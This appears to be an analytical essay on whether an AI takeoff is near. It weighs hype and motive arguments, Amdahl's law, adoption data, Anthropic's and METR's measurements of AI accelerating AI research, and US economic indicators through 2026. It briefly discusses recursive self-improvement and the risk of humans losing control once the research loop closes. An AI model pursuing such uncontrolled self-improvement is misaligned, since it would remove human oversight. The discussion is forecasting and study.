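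The argument is strongest on timing. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean anything from March 2030 (2,000 days) to mid-2038 (5,000 days). But the paper also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028. That forecast has stood for 15 years, and its date is about two years away. *AI 2027* is even more specific. The concept of deep hype fits some of these speakers well and others badly, and testing the claim that their dates shift to suit funding rounds would require comparing the predicted dates with the funding rounds over time.

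Barkett examined the language of two essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men distance themselves from hype and then make very large promises. They present AI as the next step in human history, as when Altman sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". They admit risks before returning to optimism, and they describe a future that needs companies like theirs while saying little about business. Because the essays share these features even though the two men compete and have reasons to sound different, Barkett concludes that their position in the industry shapes what they write.

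Barkett's sample is only two essays, chosen because they were alike in kind, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Barkett also makes no claim about whether the essays persuaded readers. Amodei's later *The Adolescence of Technology* is a partial test of the pattern, because it is mostly about risks instead of mentioning them and moving on. It still gives companies like Anthropic a large part in dealing with those risks.

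### Is it salesmanship?

All the speakers have something to gain. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025, and investors pay more for a company that may be about to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Kokotajlo's gain is the least obvious. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

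Many of these people also warn that AI could be catastrophic, which is unusual for people selling a product. Amodei wants an outside body to test the largest models and the government to have the power to block them. Anthropic has said that slowing the technology down, if possible, "would likely be a good thing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

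Warnings about AI can help the company that issues them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called the essay partly a "marketing message", since Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win customers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accused Amodei of using fear to hurt his competitors. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. But the testing Amodei proposes would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so it would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt most small ones.

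In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads hype unintentionally. Such critics accept a company's extraordinary claims about what its technology can do, but judge the effects to be bad instead of good. Critics of social media, for instance, had accepted the companies' boasts to advertisers about how well they could steer people's behaviour. The Council on Foreign Relations article comes close to this. Its author relies on Anthropic's report for the speed at which AI is improving itself, then criticises the company for understating the danger. Whether that is hype depends on whether the report is right. Vinsel's argument does not show that such claims are false, but it is a reason to check them before praising or condemning what they describe.

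The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that charlatanry is a poor explanation for claims that it will. He points out that people outside the AI companies also hold this view, including pioneers of AI research and forecasters with good records. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. The AI companies also have a product that plainly works, unlike Elizabeth Holmes's company, which sold blood tests that did not. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change, but not its direction.

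This is good evidence that many believers are sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right about the economy, because the successful forecasts he cites are about what AI can do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were sincere and extremely well informed in 1957, but their predicted dates were wrong by decades.

A speaker's motive affects how much their word is worth, which is a different matter from whether the claim is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeoff is near. If a company head would announce one in any case, the announcement is no evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 20%. It would be a mistake to go lower. Now suppose that an independent researcher would say the same thing with a probability of 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false. The listener should then move to

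(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%.

Critics who accuse the people making these claims of self-interest often have interests of their own. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some of the people who warn about AI are company heads hoping for a government-approved cartel, but he invests in start-ups that regulation of that kind might hold back. Edison and Moore both stood to profit from their predictions, but only Moore's held up, so judging them by motive would not have shown which prediction to trust.

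## Whether past slowness applies to AI, and what had been measured by December 2026

Some people who doubt that an AI takeoff is near accept that AI models are improving quickly. They expect the economy to change slowly anyway, because much of the delay with steam, electricity and computers came after the technology worked. Others reply that AI lacks the features that slowed those technologies. By December 2026, figures on AI's abilities, its use and the American economy made it possible to check parts of both arguments.

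### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, a person or firm deciding to adopt a product, and the product spreading through the economy. Each stage happens at its own speed, and they expect the whole sequence to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

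Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI research to slow down. They wrote that it would hold even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had adopted their view for that reason might have misunderstood it. A brilliant new model is equally weak evidence against their view. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and what happens as a result.

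Much of their case rests on safety. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, which warned hospitals of sepsis, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because they improved by gathering data on the road, and safety limited how quickly that driving could expand. Testing drugs and economic policies also requires slow experiments on people.

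Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, reached a similar conclusion from the history of investment booms. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology. He recalls that enthusiasts in the late 1990s thought the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete, while economists who knew the history of steam and electricity expected the internet's effects to take decades. He thinks the economists were basically right. He counts four booms since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end "soon".

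Three completed booms are a small sample, and "soon" doesn't specify a date. The dot-com boom is also a mixed example, because computers were already raising American productivity growth during it. But Hanson's forecast is easy to check. He suggests ignoring the details of AI and watching economic growth and the share of people with jobs. He still thinks AI will probably transform the economy one day.

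### One slow step

A process can speed up only as far as its slowest parts allow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 days of work take as long as before:

100 ÷ (20 + 0.8) = 4.8.

The project runs 4.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

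| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 50.3 times |

Widening the range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters far more than making it faster at the tasks it already does. People who agree completely about today's AI can forecast gradual change if they expect humans to keep doing the last 20% of tasks for decades, or something close to a takeoff if they expect that share to shrink to 1% within a few years.

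By June 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company cited Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process is limited in its overall effect by the parts that stay slow.

People can also loosen bottlenecks by changing how they work. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered a case where researchers had spent half their time coding and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other work would take up all their time. An eightfold rise suggests that Anthropic's researchers were partly replacing other work with code, for instance by testing more ideas instead of thinking longer about which to test. In one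 of Kwa's scenarios, coding became at least 23 times as fast, but research as a whole became only 2.75 times as fast. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

### What people spend on AI

The economist John Quiggin argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that AI can take up a growing share of the economy only if demand rises faster than prices fall. If the price of using AI falls by 90% and people use ten times as much, they spend the same as before. If they use five times as much, spending halves, and if they use thirty times as much, it triples. According to Quiggin, demand for computing has for decades stayed close to the case where spending stays the same, so information technology's share of the economy has been roughly constant despite enormous falls in price.

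He first published the argument in 2005, in a review of Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity. The book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, but he could download many other books in minutes. Progress had been very fast in one part of the economy and close to zero in others.

Quiggin sees two possible futures. Highly capable AI agents may cause AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Or AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of what they have spent on data centres. In November 2026 he thought the second looked "a bit more plausible", citing signs that spending on AI had levelled off.

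Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Demand was therefore rising much faster than prices were falling, as in Quiggin's first future, though from a small base. If spending levelled off late in 2026, that would be a sharp change, but it is too recent to tell whether it will last.

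Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much AI matters. If prices fall faster than use rises, users can benefit a great deal even as AI's share of the economy shrinks.

### Why AI might spread faster

Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did, because AI companies can reach anyone with a phone on the day they release a model and people can use it by typing ordinary sentences. Electric utilities had to build power stations and lines before most factories could use electricity. Hanson replies that creating economic value takes much more than an internet connection and a command of language, and that many firms have found it hard.

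AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that courts and hospitals are slow to install new systems, but think the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask a chatbot. One survey found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

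These surveys support the claim that AI spreads easily, but they do not show that work has been reorganised around it. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still sees patients in the same appointments. This is more like a factory attaching an electric motor to its old drive shaft than one rearranging its building to suit electric power.

Unlike the dynamo, AI could also help with the reorganising. Managers took decades to learn how to lay out an electric factory. AI Futures expects advanced AI to supply much of that kind of expertise and to help with the paperwork of converting factories. This would remove only one cause of delay, since the owners of working steam mills also had good financial reasons to wait.

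They also question whether learning from experience has to be slow. They argue that driverless cars took decades because past AI systems learned inefficiently from data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months. This is a good reply about learning, but proving that a car is safe takes a vast amount of driving however quickly the software learned.

The AI Futures writers mainly reply that ordinary firms hardly matter at first, because they expect AI companies, governments and armed forces to use AI early and intensively. AI companies are lightly regulated, know their own products and can use them to do AI research. If that research makes AI vastly more capable within a few years, estimates of how fast today's AI will spread become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures writers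 agree, but point out that progress can be continuous and still extremely fast.

### How much AI research AI does

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of AI's part in the company's own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

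The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the first estimate. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents dated July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

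By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least collaborating on more than 90%, as Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reported. No measured task had reached level 5. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own product to grade Claude's role, and the sample excluded work that nobody had written down.

Narayanan welcomed the chart in a note that month and disputed what others read into it. He set out a chain running from delegating tasks to automating them, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and finally an intelligence explosion, and argued that no link follows automatically from the one before. He gave several reasons:

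- **Software engineering.** In 2025 people expected that once AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, its output would explode and its engineers would become unnecessary. Many companies have since got there, still need engineers, and release software only moderately faster.
- **Research output.** Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Researchers who all consult similar AI models may also converge on similar ideas.
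- **Work between tasks.** People can hand over anything they can specify as a task. What remains is the work of connecting the tasks, which is hard to specify, and Narayanan thinks people will keep doing it.

Narayanan also welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people a chance to stay in control. He thinks they could lose control once the loop is fully closed, so he considers a fully closed loop a good target for regulation.

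Nine days after Anthropic's announcement, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even fully automated research would not cause one. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself (r = 1 in the simple feedback model). He argued that companies have kept up the pace of progress only by spending exponentially more, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Naam is not habitually pessimistic about technology. He was early and correct in his optimism about solar power, and he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

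### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that acceleration came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

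On METR's main measure, a combined score on many tests, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested.

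*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the report, AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

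A doubling of pace does not by itself show that AI is responsible, because an earlier acceleration of about the same size happened when AI did little AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its similar index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

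1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the amount of work alone speeds up discovery by only the square root of two. A speed-up of two to three times therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
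3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a similar gain, of twelvefold. Cotra wrote that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also judged that events were several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

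METR's findings count against Naam's statement that there was no sign of acceleration. They also show that one of Narayanan's links, from automation to faster progress, has probably held at one company. But they do not refute Naam's main argument. If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times as much research work, the loop will keep accelerating only if each new model adds enough work to make up for those low returns.

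Toby Ord pointed out another constraint in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round of the improvement loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least three months, no more than four fit into a year. But that limit is weak, because gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times in successive rounds would still multiply to 1,024 times in a year.

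### What AI can do

By December 2026, AI had passed milestones that most forecasters had expected much later. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

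A list of successes shows little about how often AI succeeds, but OpenAI's results from October give some idea. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 unsolved mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them. That is about 9%, a remarkably high rate for problems that mathematicians had not solved.

These results favour the AI Futures Project's expectation of rapid gains in ability over predictions that AI would stall. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also compatible with such gains. Mathematics also has few slow steps, since nobody has to run a trial, obtain a licence or rebuild a factory before accepting a proof.

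### How many people use it, and how much

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion users across all its products. The user count grew about eightfold in the first two years and by less than half in the third, even though the last figure covers more than ChatGPT. This slowdown looks like an S-curve passing its midpoint, although OpenAI is only one company and people may be moving to its competitors.

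Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Fortune (2026) that AI was spreading across the United States faster than any major technology of the past century. That is plausible in terms of the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such comparisons leave out how much people use a technology and what it costs to start. A personal computer was a major purchase in the 1980s, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free.

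They cited a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this could raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive:

3.5% × 25% = 0.875%.

If AI assisted with a fifth of all working hours and had the same effect, productivity would rise by 5%. Spread over five years, that gain would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, roughly what computers added during the late 1990s. A larger effect would require AI to replace whole hours of work instead of speeding them up.

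AI Futures replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one short conversation can influence a major decision. It also expected the hours to rise quickly.

Figures on firms come mostly from Anthropic and cover only its own customers. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in September 2025, 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, with companies often handing over a full task. This is the share of their Claude use that was automated, not the share of their work, so a firm that used Claude only to automate one small job would count as fully automated.

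Another Anthropic study compared what AI could do with what people used it for. The Decoder reported that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but that people were using Claude for only 33%. Some of the gap must come from people using other companies' models. The rest fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that use lags behind ability, and it appears in the field where AI is easiest to adopt.

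People were delegating more by mid-2026. Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out long tasks. To produce a blog post or article, people typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in a chat, but gave only one instruction in Claude Code. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and few worked in construction, transport or food preparation.

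### Output and jobs

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It was higher than the 1.3% average of 2005 to 2015 and lower than the 2.8% average of 1995 to 2004. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

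Nobody can tell from that figure how much AI contributed, and official statistics may be understating productivity for now if the J-curve argument is right. Building AI also raises output whether or not the AI later proves useful. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter, partly because companies were spending so much on data centres, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026).

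Employment shows no sign of mass replacement by AI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The true number could be lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because they may stop hiring without announcing it.

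Early in 2026, Joel Becker of METR warned that economic statistics lag by some months, while much of the improvement in AI was very recent, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. The warning was fair, but figures for late 2026 still show no effect from the AI of early 2026, which slow adoption can explain and a lag of a few months cannot.

### The Takeoff Tracker

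The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 US economic indicators that should rise if AI caused explosive growth. Three come from William Nordhaus's earlier tests for an economic singularity. The researchers left out another of his indicators, capital per unit of output, because they were unsure whether a takeoff would raise or lower it.

They grade each indicator in four steps:

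1. They express it so that an increase points towards takeoff.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to the figures up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997.
3. They simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and that the indicator has fluctuated around its 2010 level since then.
4. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones.

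The grades in June 2026 were:

| Grade | Position among the simulated values | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 95th percentile or higher | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | 80th to 95th | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | 20th to 80th | Growth in output, labour productivity, TFP and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share through the supply chain |
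| Contradictory | 20th or lower | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would have landed in the top two grades by chance, and five did. But the indicators are related, and four of the five concern what companies buy and build: software, research, computers and electricity. The measures of what the economy produces were all neutral. In nuclear power, heavy investment was followed by disappointment, and in the 1920s it was followed by a surge in productivity, so it can't show which will follow.

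Real interest rates were neutral too, with no clear sign in the bond market that investors expected a takeoff. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money.

The strong grade for capital's share of income should be read with care. The simulated paths stay level after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually earn a strong grade. Suppose a share was 35% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.2 points a year since the 1990s. At that pace, it would reach 38.2% in 2026, well above most of the simulated paths, which hover around 35%. The researchers chose this method so that a lasting trend would count as evidence. They note that capital's share is continuing a rise that began long before modern AI.

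Other figures also show workers' share falling. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). A takeoff would lower the share because machines would do more of the work, but so would greater market power, which lets firms charge more without paying workers more. The share can also fall when companies spend more on computer chips, because gross income includes money that only replaces worn-out equipment, and chips are replaced much sooner than buildings. Ordinary technical change can lower it too, as in North Carolina's electrified factories, where pay rose by less than output.

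A better test is the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier down to the mine. This measure comes closer than the others to Cotra's idea of measuring takeoff by physical technology. The share would approach 100% if machines could build more machines without people, but it was flat or falling slightly.

Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor all expected statistics like these at this stage. A fast takeoff might not have shown up in them yet either, because AI Futures expects AI companies to feel its effects first. In 2025, AI Futures wrote that a self-improvement loop would begin within 2 to 10 years. Ordinary growth and employment in 2026 therefore count only slightly against that forecast, but they would count heavily if they lasted into the late 2030s.
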